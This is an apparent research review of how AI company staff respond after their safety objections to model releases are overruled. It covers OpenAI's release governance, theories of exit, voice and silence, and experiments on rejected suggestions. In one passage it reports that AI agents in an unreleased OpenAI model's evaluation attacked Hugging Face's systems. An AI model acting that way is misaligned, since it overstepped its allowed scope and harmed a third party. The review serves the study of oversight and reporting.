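# What AI developers' staff do after their objection to a release is overruled, and whether they report concerns again

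## How a release decision is made and what it means to be overruled

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and write up the results, and then somebody senior decides whether to go ahead. Some staff object that the tests were too short or the launch date is too early, and some of them are overruled. What they do next matters to people outside the company, who rarely see an unreleased model and depend on staff to report concerns. There appears to be no published study that follows such staff over time, so most evidence about them is indirect.

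Here, a release decision means a company's decision to make a model or product available, to keep to a launch date, or to shorten the tests before launch. An objection is overruled if it reached someone with authority over the release and did not change the decision.

### From test results to a decision

After a summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk governance was 20%, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. (The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.)

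OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it states clearly who decides. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was still the published text in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. It may soon be replaced, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, looked as if it might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattack.

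The framework covers three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold for each. A model that crosses High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that crosses Critical also needs them during development. The framework applies only to risks of "severe harm," which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

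Work on a release starts with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs more study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.

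This process produces only a recommendation. What OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that SAG has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

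That committee has gained power since OpenAI wrote version 2. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release. The committee now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models too. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that the members serve part-time and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

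An employee can object at any of these points, and some of the most consequential points now come well before launch. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

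Other objections never go to the SAG. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in version 2 and handles harms below the severity threshold elsewhere, so a researcher who thinks a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it would have to raise that with someone else. Objections that do go to the SAG can be overruled for reasons that have little to do with the model's own test results. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's.

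### Four ways to lose

People who complain that a company "ignored" a warning can mean quite different things by it.

In the best case, the decision-maker weighs the objection, rejects it and explains why. The objector may still disagree, but knows what evidence might change a later decision. OpenAI partly meets this standard. It documents SAG's reasoning, lets employees request a summary of test results and of SAG's recommendation (with limits for highly sensitive information), and promises to publish its reasons for major deployments. However, its framework does not require anyone to reply to the person who objected.

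An objector who is overruled without reasons learns only that the launch is going ahead. SAG must give Leadership a rationale for each recommendation, but Leadership does not have to tell SAG why it declined one. The published account of a launch may still give some of the reasons.

Some objections get no answer, and the objector cannot tell whether they were quickly dismissed or never read. Strictly speaking, an objection is overruled only if it reached someone with authority over the release. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports that someone has broken the framework, but a complaint that Leadership followed every step and still misjudged the risk may not count as such a report.

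Finally, the company may decide without consulting its reviewers, or consult them only after it has decided. The objection is then usually about the procedure, and it may come after the release. Skipping SAG and skipping the automated tests look alike from outside, but only skipping the tests breaks OpenAI's rules. Leadership may decide without SAG, but every covered model must go through the tests before deployment. A model outside the framework's scope needs neither SAG's review nor the tests, though SAG decides whether a model is in scope when that is unclear.

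Actual disputes will often be messier than any of these. Someone who wanted OpenAI to cancel a launch may get a two-week delay or a restricted release instead. That person may well feel defeated, but the objection had an effect, and it would be wrong to group it with objections that had none.

### What an objector can do next

Once the decision has gone the other way, an objector has roughly seven courses open. They differ a great deal in who finds out.

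| Response | What managers can see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and keep objecting | Further objections, to this release or the next | Almost nothing |
| Comply and fall silent | Someone who seems to have come round | Nothing |
| Move to another team | A transfer, perhaps with a reason | At most a new job title |
| Resign quietly | A departure, perhaps with an exit interview | A departure without a stated cause |
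| Resign and speak | A departure and a public statement | The same |
| Report to a regulator | Possibly nothing until the regulator makes contact | Nothing unless the regulator acts openly or the report leaks |
| Speak to the press | A published story, often with an unnamed source | The same |

People combine these courses. Someone might object to three launches in a row, move to another team and resign a year later, so what a study finds they did depends on when it asks them. Silence, which means holding back a concern one still has, is the hardest course to identify, because employees who were persuaded by the reasons for a launch also stop objecting and look the same to colleagues. People stay silent from fear or because speaking up seems useless. Researchers call the belief that speaking up is safe "voice safety" and the belief that it is useful "voice efficacy".

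### Dissent and whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Many disagreements about releases don't fit that definition well. For example, a researcher might put the chance that a model enables a serious attack at 3% while the CEO puts it at 0.3%, though both agree that the company ran every test it had promised. The launch may break no law, and the researcher has no hidden fact to disclose, only a different judgment that a regulator would have little to check against. If the company had skipped the tests and claimed otherwise, the researcher would have a fact to disclose, and an outsider could check it against a rule.

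Company policies can make it harder to tell whether a release broke the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. OpenAI meets this law with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. So an employee could show that a launch broke the Preparedness Framework without showing that it broke the law. But OpenAI complicates this distinction by referring readers of the *Frontier Governance Framework* back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

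Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattack, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework to set out those safeguards and was improvising them. Axios reported that OpenAI had already paused some of the Astra work until it could meet a tougher security standard. An employee who considered the new safeguards too weak would be disagreeing with a judgment, while one who believed that OpenAI had not honoured the halt clause would be alleging a breach of company policy. The second employee would still have to find a matching duty in law before calling the breach illegal. What the law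 protects in each case is a separate, technical question.

### Objectors can be wrong

An overruled objector may be wrong. Reviewers may have test results that the objector has not seen, and people who spend all day on one risk may come to overrate it. The outcome of a release is also limited evidence of who was right. A researcher who gives a launch a 5% chance of causing serious harm expects no such harm in nineteen cases out of twenty.

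An accident can also happen without anyone having refused good advice. On 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a particular evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Not For Private Gain's account contains no sign that a superior overruled the responders, who seem to have made the wrong call themselves.

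A company cannot give every employee a veto without blocking many sound releases. Suppose that 200 people work closely enough on a launch to object to it, and that each independently has a 1% chance of objecting mistakenly. The chance that at least one of them blocks a sound release is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is still about 18%. These numbers are invented and real objections are not independent, but the problem remains under many other assumptions.

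A more serious proposal is to give a body of reviewers a veto. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove Leadership's ability to override SAG. This would take the final decision about the danger away from the executive under the most commercial pressure to launch. But as long as Leadership picks SAG's members every year, a veto might give SAG less independence than it seems to. It also wouldn't help an employee whose objection SAG itself rejects.

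### The cases nobody sees

Outsiders learn mainly about people who resigned and spoke, or who went to the press. Suppose two companies each have 100 overruled objectors. At the first, 60 stay and keep objecting, 20 stay and fall silent, 15 leave quietly, and 5 leave and speak. At the second, 15 stay and keep objecting, 65 stay and fall silent, and the departures are the same. A newspaper reader would see five people speaking out from each company and could not tell that four times as many kept objecting at the first. The number of public resignations is therefore very weak evidence of whether being overruled makes staff less willing to report the next concern.

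Successful objections are also hard to see. The public knows of the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for delay only because its chair had to testify at a trial, and the dates and reasons are still not public. The visible record therefore probably overstates how often objectors lose and how often losing makes them leave. It can also lead readers to see a protest where there may have been none. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face breach, but the timing alone does not show whether he had lost an argument.

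Some kinds of evidence avoid part of this problem. Theories of why employees speak up at least predict what the unseen majority might do. Experimenters can reject people's advice and then observe every participant, including those who go quiet, although laboratory volunteers have no career or equity at stake. Surveys can include staff who stayed, if they respond. Case reports and departure statements give more detail but come from the visible few. After an accident, investigators can recover memos that nobody would otherwise have published, but only for decisions that went wrong. Contracts, policies and laws show what an objector stood to lose, but not what anyone did.

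## Theories of how being overruled changes later reporting

Theories of what people do after being overruled at work mostly predate today's AI companies, and they disagree with one another. They are about dissatisfied customers, office workers and laboratory volunteers, so applying them to a researcher who has failed to stop a model launch takes some extrapolation.

### Leaving or protesting

The best-known theory of how people respond to disagreement with their organisation is in the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives voice more time to work. If Hirschman is right, a loyal employee who loses an argument about a launch will tend to object again before resigning, while a less attached colleague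 with a good job offer will tend to leave sooner.

The threat of exit can also make voice more effective. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats the choice between leaving and speaking up as a game in which leaders can prevent exit by changing policy. Members give something up whether they leave or speak up, but those who have a voice get a share of what is gained by preventing exit. For example, if losing a safety team would cost a company 10 units and delaying a launch would cost it 6, the company gains 4 by delaying, and the team can bargain for a share of that gain. If the company could replace the team for 3 units, it would rather let the team go. Objectors may therefore conclude from a refusal that the company is not very worried about losing them.

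Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization loses its strongest critics. If the five most worried people in a team of twenty at an AI company resign, the remaining fifteen will probably object less often than the twenty did, even if none of them has become less willing to object. A fall in the number of objections is therefore poor evidence that being overruled discourages staff from objecting.

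People can remain exposed to an organisation's harms after they leave it. A customer who switches to another make of car escapes the faults of the old one, but a researcher who thinks a model could help someone start an epidemic is no safer after resigning. Hirschman saw that this gives people a reason to stay and limit the damage, and that it can keep them in place for too long. He discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration, where colleagues came to expect their dissent and discount it. Colleagues may likewise discount someone who objects to every launch, in which case frequent objections would not mean that voice was working.

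Loyalty may not protect people from discouragement. In *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a review of research written for managers, Rosen reports that rejection can be particularly painful for employees who intend to stay, because they care about contributing to the organisation's success. The people with the most reason to object again may therefore also be hurt most by being overruled.

### Learning that objecting is useless

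Many employees neither leave nor protest. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 article, Morrison and Milliken try to explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems that everybody can see. They say managers tend to find criticism from subordinates more threatening and less credible than criticism from above. Some managers also assume that employees are self-interested and that the people at the top know best. When staff object to a plan, these managers attribute the objection to resistance to change or a failure to understand, and they may show annoyance at whoever raised it.

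Employees then work out together what this behaviour means. If management meets their opinions with resistance or denial, they are likely to conclude that speaking up is risky or not worth the effort. They can easily conclude more than the evidence supports. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues decide the dissent was the cause, and the story spreads. Employees may also conclude that managers ignore all suggestions after seeing them ignore a few about one policy.

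Unlike Hirschman's theory, this one predicts that overruling one objection could silence colleagues who never objected, especially in a stable group whose members depend on each other's work and talk often. A team that works together on every launch sounds like such a group.

There is better evidence that employees often stay silent than that being overruled makes them silent. Morrison and Milliken found that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work, but this could have many causes. It is also unclear how much of the silence comes from fear and how much from a sense of futility. When Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees at knowledge companies, the belief that speaking up would make no difference was the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor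 Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. Rosen cites later evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. A credible promise not to punish objectors helps with fear, but it gives employees no reason to think that anyone will listen.

### When a report is worth making

An inequality helps to separate these two motives. A person reports if p × B exceeds q × L, where p is the chance that the report changes the outcome, B is the value of that change to the person, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss from it. Here p measures voice efficacy, and voice safety is high when q is low.

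The numbers below are only illustrative. B and L are both 100 in every row, and the last column gives the smallest B at which the person would still report.

| Situation | p | q | p × B | q × L | Decision | Smallest B for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any refusal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | 10 | Report | Just over 33 |
| After an unexplained refusal | 0.08 | 0.15 | 8 | 15 | Stay silent | Just over 187 |
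| After a reasoned refusal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | Report | Just over 50 |

The unexplained refusal lowers the value of reporting from +20 to −7. The lower chance of success accounts for 22 of that drop, and the higher chance of retaliation accounts for the other 5. Even if the company brought the chance of retaliation, q, back down to 0.10, the person would stay silent, because the expected gain from reporting (8) would still be less than the expected loss (10).

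The last column suggests that overruled staff will withhold only their less serious concerns. After an unexplained refusal, this person would still report a concern twice as serious as the original, but not one equally serious. A manager who hears only the most serious warnings could easily conclude that the lesser problems have gone away.

One refusal should not usually lower p as far as 0.08. For example, an employee might at first think it equally likely that the company accepts 55% of good objections or only 5% of them, which makes p 0.30. If the employee updates correctly and learns only that the company refused, p falls to about 0.21 after one refusal and drops below 0.08 only after four. Someone who reaches 0.08 after a single refusal has therefore either overreacted, as Morrison and Milliken would expect, or treated the lack of an explanation as further evidence that the company rejects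 most good objections. That inference may be reasonable if companies usually explain their refusals when they have taken an objection seriously.

An outside channel becomes the better choice when its expected value is above zero and above that of another internal report. If a report to a regulator has a 25% chance of changing the outcome and a 20% chance of bringing retaliation, and B and L are again 100, its expected value is 25 − 20 = 5. The internal report is worth more than that both at the start (20) and after a reasoned refusal (10), so the person has no reason to go outside. After the unexplained refusal, the internal report is worth −7, and reporting to the regulator becomes the best option.

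However, outside reports may also carry a larger penalty. If L is 150 for a report to the regulator, that report is worth −5, which is better than trying the company again but worse than doing nothing. An outside penalty above 125 leaves this person silent, because it deters the outside report without making an internal one any more attractive.

The inequality treats speaking up as a means to an end, but people sometimes value it for itself. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman conceded that he had underrated voice in some situations, including those where the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit. If the person in the example places a value of 10 on having done the right thing, the total benefit is 18 even after an unexplained refusal, and they report. This might explain why some people keep objecting when they expect to lose. Including this value also makes the model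 harder to refute, because one can explain almost any report by supposing that the person valued a clear conscience.

### Fair hearings and empty ones

The example assumed that an explanation keeps p high and q low. Research on procedural justice, meaning how fair people think a decision process is, gives some reason to expect this. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that fair procedures affect people's reactions more when the outcome is bad, and that the outcome matters more when the procedure is unfair. Objectors who lose have more reason to dwell on how the company decided than those who win, so a fair hearing should do the most good when the company overrules someone.

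Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, argues that people resent a disappointing outcome most when they can imagine a better one and think that somebody's improper conduct prevented it. In an experiment Folger and colleagues published in 1983, volunteers competed for a reward and lost under an unjustified scoring procedure. Some believed they would have won under fair scoring, while others believed they would have lost anyway. The unfair procedure caused resentment only in the first group.

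Two researchers may both consider it improper when a company cuts back testing before a launch. Folger's theory predicts much more resentment from the one who thinks the full tests would have revealed a serious problem and stopped the release than from the one who thinks the model would have passed.

Objectors should also be more upset at being overruled if they came close to succeeding. Folger describes an earlier study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two travellers reach the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time and the other that his left five minutes ago, and 96% of participants thought the second traveller would be more upset. At OpenAI, for instance, an objector who persuades the Safety Advisory Group but is then overruled by Leadership may be more upset than one whose objection never got that far.

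People also tend to imagine what would have happened if events had taken their normal course. Staff who have a detailed release process know what the normal course is. A company that publishes such a process and then bypasses it may therefore cause more resentment than one that never promised anything. This is an extrapolation from Folger's theory, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI staff.

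An employee who resents being overruled might withdraw, or might become more willing to go to a journalist. A contented employee might cooperate by dropping the matter. This serves the public only if the company was right, because a fair hearing can also placate someone who should have kept pressing.

The frustration effect more directly challenges the idea that hearings help. People who get to speak and then see that it made no difference may feel worse treated than if nobody had asked them. Researchers trace the effect to Folger's *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977). *Voice Resilience* (King, 2015), a thesis on how people respond to rejected suggestions, describes a study in which employees whose ideas had no effect came to see the consultation as "pseudo voice", a chance to speak to managers who never intended to consider what they heard. The study also found more conflict within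 these employees' groups.

Both effects could be real. Folger argues that people judge a procedure by the results they expect it to produce on average, so someone can be overruled once and still consider the process fair. After repeated defeats, an objector may reasonably suspect that the company sets the launch date before it holds the meeting. On this reading, a hearing keeps people willing to report again as long as they believe it could have changed the decision. Explanations should help most when they include something a company would say only if it had considered the objection, such as which test result would have changed its mind.

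A fair hearing can also discourage someone from raising later concerns. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues argue in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* that people draw stronger conclusions about themselves from an outcome when the process was fair. An objector who loses in a rigged meeting can blame the meeting, but one who loses after a careful and honest discussion may decide that their own judgment is poor and leave the next concern to somebody else. That conclusion might be right for someone who is often wrong, but someone who correctly warned of an unlikely harm could also reach it.

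### What a company learns from a quiet launch

A company that overrules an objection and releases the model usually sees nothing go wrong. To see how little this proves about the objection, consider a manager who thinks it equally likely that the objector is right or wrong. If the objector is right, the launch has a 5% chance of causing visible harm, and if the objector is wrong, the chance is 1%. After a quiet launch, the probability that the objector was right is

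(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

After one launch without visible harm, the manager's belief that the objector was right should fall from 50% to about 49%. Visible harm would have raised it to 83%. Ten launches in a row without visible harm, each with the same risks and independent of the others, would lower it only to about 40%, because there would be a 60% chance of that result even if the objector were right.

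A quiet launch can be much better evidence than this, as another invented example shows. An objector might give a new chatbot a 60% chance of causing a visible scandal, while the company gives it 1%. If no scandal follows, the probability that the objector was right falls from 50% to 29%. The company cannot check objections about rare catastrophes this way, which are the kind frontier safety frameworks exist to address.

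A company that treats the uneventful launch as proof that the objector was wrong will trust the objector less next time. The objector, who has updated correctly, still thinks the original warning was about as good as before. The company's loss of trust lowers p for a reason almost unrelated to the quality of the warning, and the objector may well notice. If others then stop raising concerns as well, managers may mistake their discouragement for further evidence that the launch was safe. Morrison and Milliken point out that top managers can read silence as a sign of consensus and success.

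The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the decisions that preceded the loss of a space shuttle. People notice something that departs from their original expectations, judge the risk acceptable, and then start the next decision from that judgment. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or acting in bad faith.

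For example, a company that normally tests its models for four weeks might allow two weeks for one urgent launch. Nothing bad happens, and two weeks becomes the usual period. When another urgent launch gets one week, an objector's colleagues think testing has been cut by one week, although it is three weeks shorter than the original standard. The launches without incident have changed what the company regards as a departure from good practice, as well as its estimate of the risk.

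Normalisation would also reduce reporting even if employees felt neither afraid to report nor that reporting was futile, because those who have come to regard a one-week test as ordinary have no concern to report. They could still give excellent ratings in a survey that asked whether they felt free to speak up.

### Telling the theories apart

Rosen notes that researchers have studied what makes people speak up much more than what happens after managers accept or reject their ideas. The limited findings suggest that people speak up less after a rejection. Almost all of these theories are consistent with this, especially if nobody explained the rejection, so the findings do little to distinguish between them.

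Comparing people who were overruled after a hearing with people the company never consulted would be more informative. If hearings help, the first group should report more of their later concerns. The frustration effect implies the reverse, at least for people who think the hearing was a sham. Researchers would need to follow both groups through several refusals, because a benefit seen after the first might disappear by the fourth. They could also use interviews to find out whether objectors who stop reporting after a fair hearing have lost confidence in their own judgment, which would support Brockner and colleagues, or in the company.

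Morrison and Milliken's theory could also be tested on colleagues who only saw an objection overruled. It implies that they too should become less willing to report concerns, especially in close teams. If only the objector goes quiet, personal disappointment would be a better explanation than a shared belief that speaking up is useless.

Hirschman's account and the inequality can also give opposite predictions. Suppose two researchers lose the same argument, and one of them will forfeit valuable shares if she leaves within a year. In Hirschman's account, having more to lose by leaving is a reason to use voice, so she should be more likely than her colleague to object again. But if she fears dismissal, the same shares raise L, and the inequality predicts that she is more likely to keep quiet. A company could track objections and resignations before and after employees gain the right to keep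 such shares when they leave. A rise in objections would suggest that fear of losing the shares had kept people quiet, while a rise in resignations alone would suggest that the shares had mainly kept them from leaving.

To detect normalisation, one could privately ask long-serving staff and recent arrivals for their views on the same test plan. Long-serving staff who are afraid or have given up should still see the problem. If only the newcomers see it, standards may have slipped, or the long-serving staff may know more about which tests matter. Asking them to judge a plan by the company's own written standard from two years earlier would help show which explanation is right.

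All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies do not reject objections at random. They probably reject weak objections more often, and people who make weak objections may have fewer good ones later. If these people report less after being overruled, the refusal may not be the cause. A convincing study would compare objections of similar strength that happened to reach different managers, some who explain their refusals and some who do not.

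## Experiments on people whose advice was rejected

The closest thing to such a study is an experiment from King's 2015 thesis, in which students played employees of a fictional marketing firm. The manager rejected everyone's suggestions, but King randomly varied how the manager's reply turned them down. She then counted how many suggestions the students made when they got a second chance.

### Ten ways to turn down a suggestion

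King recruited 532 undergraduates for two half-hour online sessions. In the first, they read their supervisor's marketing plan and flyer and could suggest improvements. Three to five days later, they learned that the supervisor would not use their ideas, saw materials for a new client, and could comment again. King dropped 139 people who had suggested nothing in the first session and 69 who did not complete the second. The remaining 324 had an average age of 19, 83% were women, and about half had jobs.

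Eight of the ten groups received an explanation. It was either specific or vague, and either considerate (polite, with some concern for the recipient) or blunt, and the reason given was either the quality of the ideas or a lack of resources. The ninth group heard only that the supervisor would not use their ideas, and the tenth got a cash bonus of unstated size.

Because no group had its ideas accepted, the experiment can compare kinds of refusal, but it can't show whether refusal itself makes people speak less.

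After their second chance to comment, participants rated on five-point scales whether speaking up at the firm would make a difference (voice efficacy), whether it was safe (voice safety) and how willing they were to do it. King also counted their suggestions, the only measure of what participants did. This count had a correlation of just 0.13 with their stated willingness to speak up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most research on rejected advice relies on stated intentions, so it may be a poor guide to what people do.

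King's main positive finding is that a considerate explanation raised voice safety. The effect was statistically significant after she adjusted for self-esteem, resilience and how safe people had felt in the first session, but she says in a footnote that her hypothesis tests were not significant without the control variables. The effect was also small, with unadjusted averages of 3.76 after a considerate explanation and 3.68 after a blunt one, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

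She also reports that considerate explanations led people to speak up more by making them feel safer. People who rated the explanation one point more considerate scored 0.13 points higher on voice safety, and each additional point of safety went with 0.44 points more stated willingness to speak up. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.06 points on willingness. The indirect effect on actual suggestions was about 0.05 per person, with borderline statistical significance.

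This second step is weaker than it looks because the analysis must have relied on how participants rated the reply, not on random assignment. It covered all 324 participants, but only 260 had received an explanation that King had made considerate or blunt. Participants who already felt safe with the supervisor may have rated the same reply more favorably. The two groups made nearly the same number of suggestions, averaging 1.92 after a considerate explanation and 2.02 after a blunt one.

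The table compares the best and worst explanations with the other two replies.

| Reply | People | Voice efficacy | Voice safety | Stated willingness to speak | Suggestions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and considerate | 66 | 3.66 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.97 |
| Vague and blunt | 62 | 3.54 | 3.71 | 3.74 | 1.97 |
| Cash bonus | 32 | 3.63 | 3.59 | 3.81 | 2.38 |
| No reply | 32 | 3.39 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 2.16 |

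People who got no reply had significantly lower voice efficacy than people who got a specific and considerate reply, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. They also said they were less willing to speak up. They made slightly more suggestions, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

King found no significant difference between no reply and a vague, blunt one, and concludes that saying something may not be better than saying nothing. The experiment was too small to show this, though it may be true. With groups of 32 and 62, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is half a point on the efficacy scale, and the observed difference was 0.15 points. The same caution applies to her finding that a bonus did about as well as an explanation.

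Efficacy predicted speaking up better than safety did. A one-point higher efficacy rating was associated with 0.45 more suggestions, while safety did not significantly predict the number. Efficacy accounted for 82% of the variation in suggestions that the two ratings explained, but the full model, including personality measures, explained only 8% of the total variation. Participants also gave these ratings after their second round of suggestions, so those who had just made several may have been reluctant to call the effort a waste of time.

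Specific reasons had no significant effect on efficacy in King's experiment. But participants rated even the specific explanations at only 2.37 out of 5 for specificity, against 1.87 for the vague ones, so we can conclude little from her result about replies that give detailed reasons.

Whether the supervisor blamed the rejection on the ideas or the budget also made no difference to how effective or safe people felt it was to speak up. People told that their ideas were at fault said they were more willing to speak up again than those told it was the budget (3.81 against 3.65), but they made fewer suggestions (1.83 against 2.12). A company that overrules a safety objection can similarly blame the objector's evidence or the launch schedule, and these results give little reason to prefer either explanation.

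### Employees who remember a refusal

A Rice University press release, *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019), describes two further studies that King, Ann Marie Ryan and Linn Van Dyne published that year. In the first, 197 workers recalled a suggestion that their supervisor had rejected. They rated the supervisor's explanation and said how the experience had made them feel and how likely they were to speak up in future. In the second, 223 students played interns at a marketing firm. Each received one of four refusals, ranging from considerate and well explained to insensitive and poorly explained, and then had another chance to make suggestions.

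In both studies, considerate explanations predicted that people would feel safe speaking up and would later do so, but specific explanations did not. The worker study is valuable because the refusals were real, but it relies on memory. An employee who gets on well with a manager may remember an old refusal as kinder than it was, and may also be willing to speak up because of that relationship. The student study has nearly the same design as the thesis, so it adds little evidence from a new setting.

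An earlier study by Landau (2009), which King summarises, included the comparison that King's experiment lacked. It covered employees whose suggestions had succeeded, those whose suggestions had failed, and those who had chosen not to speak. The employees whose suggestions had failed thought the process least fair, had the lowest opinion of how their supervisor handled suggestions, and were the least willing to speak up in future.

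Employees who had been refused were less willing to speak up than people who had never spoken. Those who had spoken up were presumably more willing to begin with, so being refused probably discouraged some of them. However, Landau's groups were not random, and employees with hostile supervisors may have been more likely both to be turned down and to give up. The study also measured intentions, which King found to be only weakly correlated with behaviour.

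Researchers have more evidence about explanations for other kinds of bad news, such as dismissals, poor appraisals and unwanted relocations. A 2003 meta-analysis by Shaw and colleagues found that employees were 43% less likely to retaliate against the organisation if they received an adequate explanation, but none of the studies it combined was about a rejected suggestion. Gilliland and Beckstein (1996) may offer a closer parallel. They studied authors whose papers a journal had rejected, and found that the better the explanation, the more willing the authors were to submit there again. Like AI researchers, these authors were experts with some professional pride at stake, but they could usually submit the paper to another journal, an option with no equivalent for someone overruled on a release.

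Research that King cites found that many managers still give vague explanations for bad news or none, partly because they worry about causing distress and partly because they fear lawsuits. An AI company has an obvious reason to fear lawsuits too, because a written answer to a safety objection would be awkward evidence in court if the objector turned out to be right.

### Heard before the decision, or after it

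In these studies, the manager at least appears to have considered the suggestion, whereas a company might hear objections after it has already decided.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had students work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards, when they could no longer influence the goal, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of why giving an opinion made the procedure seem fairer.

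*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports a similar result. In two studies, students assessed their own written work after hearing one of three promises about how much their assessment could influence the mark. Those who felt their view was appreciated thought the process was fairer.

King also describes Avery and Quinones (2002), which found that among people who thought speaking up had little influence, those who spoke up gave lower ratings of fairness. King cites research on "pseudo voice", or sham consultation, as evidence that it makes people speak up less.

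The pseudo-voice study was a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation, not an experiment in which people's ideas were rejected. Employees who said they had more opportunity to influence decisions also said they spoke up more often, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. Employees who reported speaking up less also reported more conflict in their team.

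The benefit of having an opportunity to speak was statistically clear where employees reported average or low disregard from managers, and faded where they reported more. So an invitation to speak may do little good if people think nobody is listening, but the study did not establish that inviting people makes them speak less. Few of these employees seem to have felt ignored, since their average rating for managerial disregard was 2.08 out of 7. Everyone also answered at one time, so the study can't rule out that quarrels in some teams led people to stop speaking.

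Fourteen managers answered the same questions and rated their own disregard for employees' input at 2.50, somewhat higher than the employees rated it. With so few managers, this is only weak evidence that employees overestimate how much their views count.

These results may be compatible, because speaking too late is different from being misled. An experimenter who openly sets the goal and then asks for opinions is not pretending that they will change it. If an AI company has already decided to launch, it might do better to tell the objector so and offer to record the objection than to hold a meeting that looks like a real consultation. This is only a guess about reporting, because the experiments on timing measured whether people thought the procedure was fair and did not test whether the students would report a second problem.

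### Suggestions and warnings

King's students were giving marketing tips, but someone who objects to a release is usually giving a warning. Researchers call ideas for improvement "promotive" voice and warnings about harm "prohibitive" voice. Nieberle and Fladerer (*Voice Echoes*, 2025) reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up and found that the two often affect the speaker differently.

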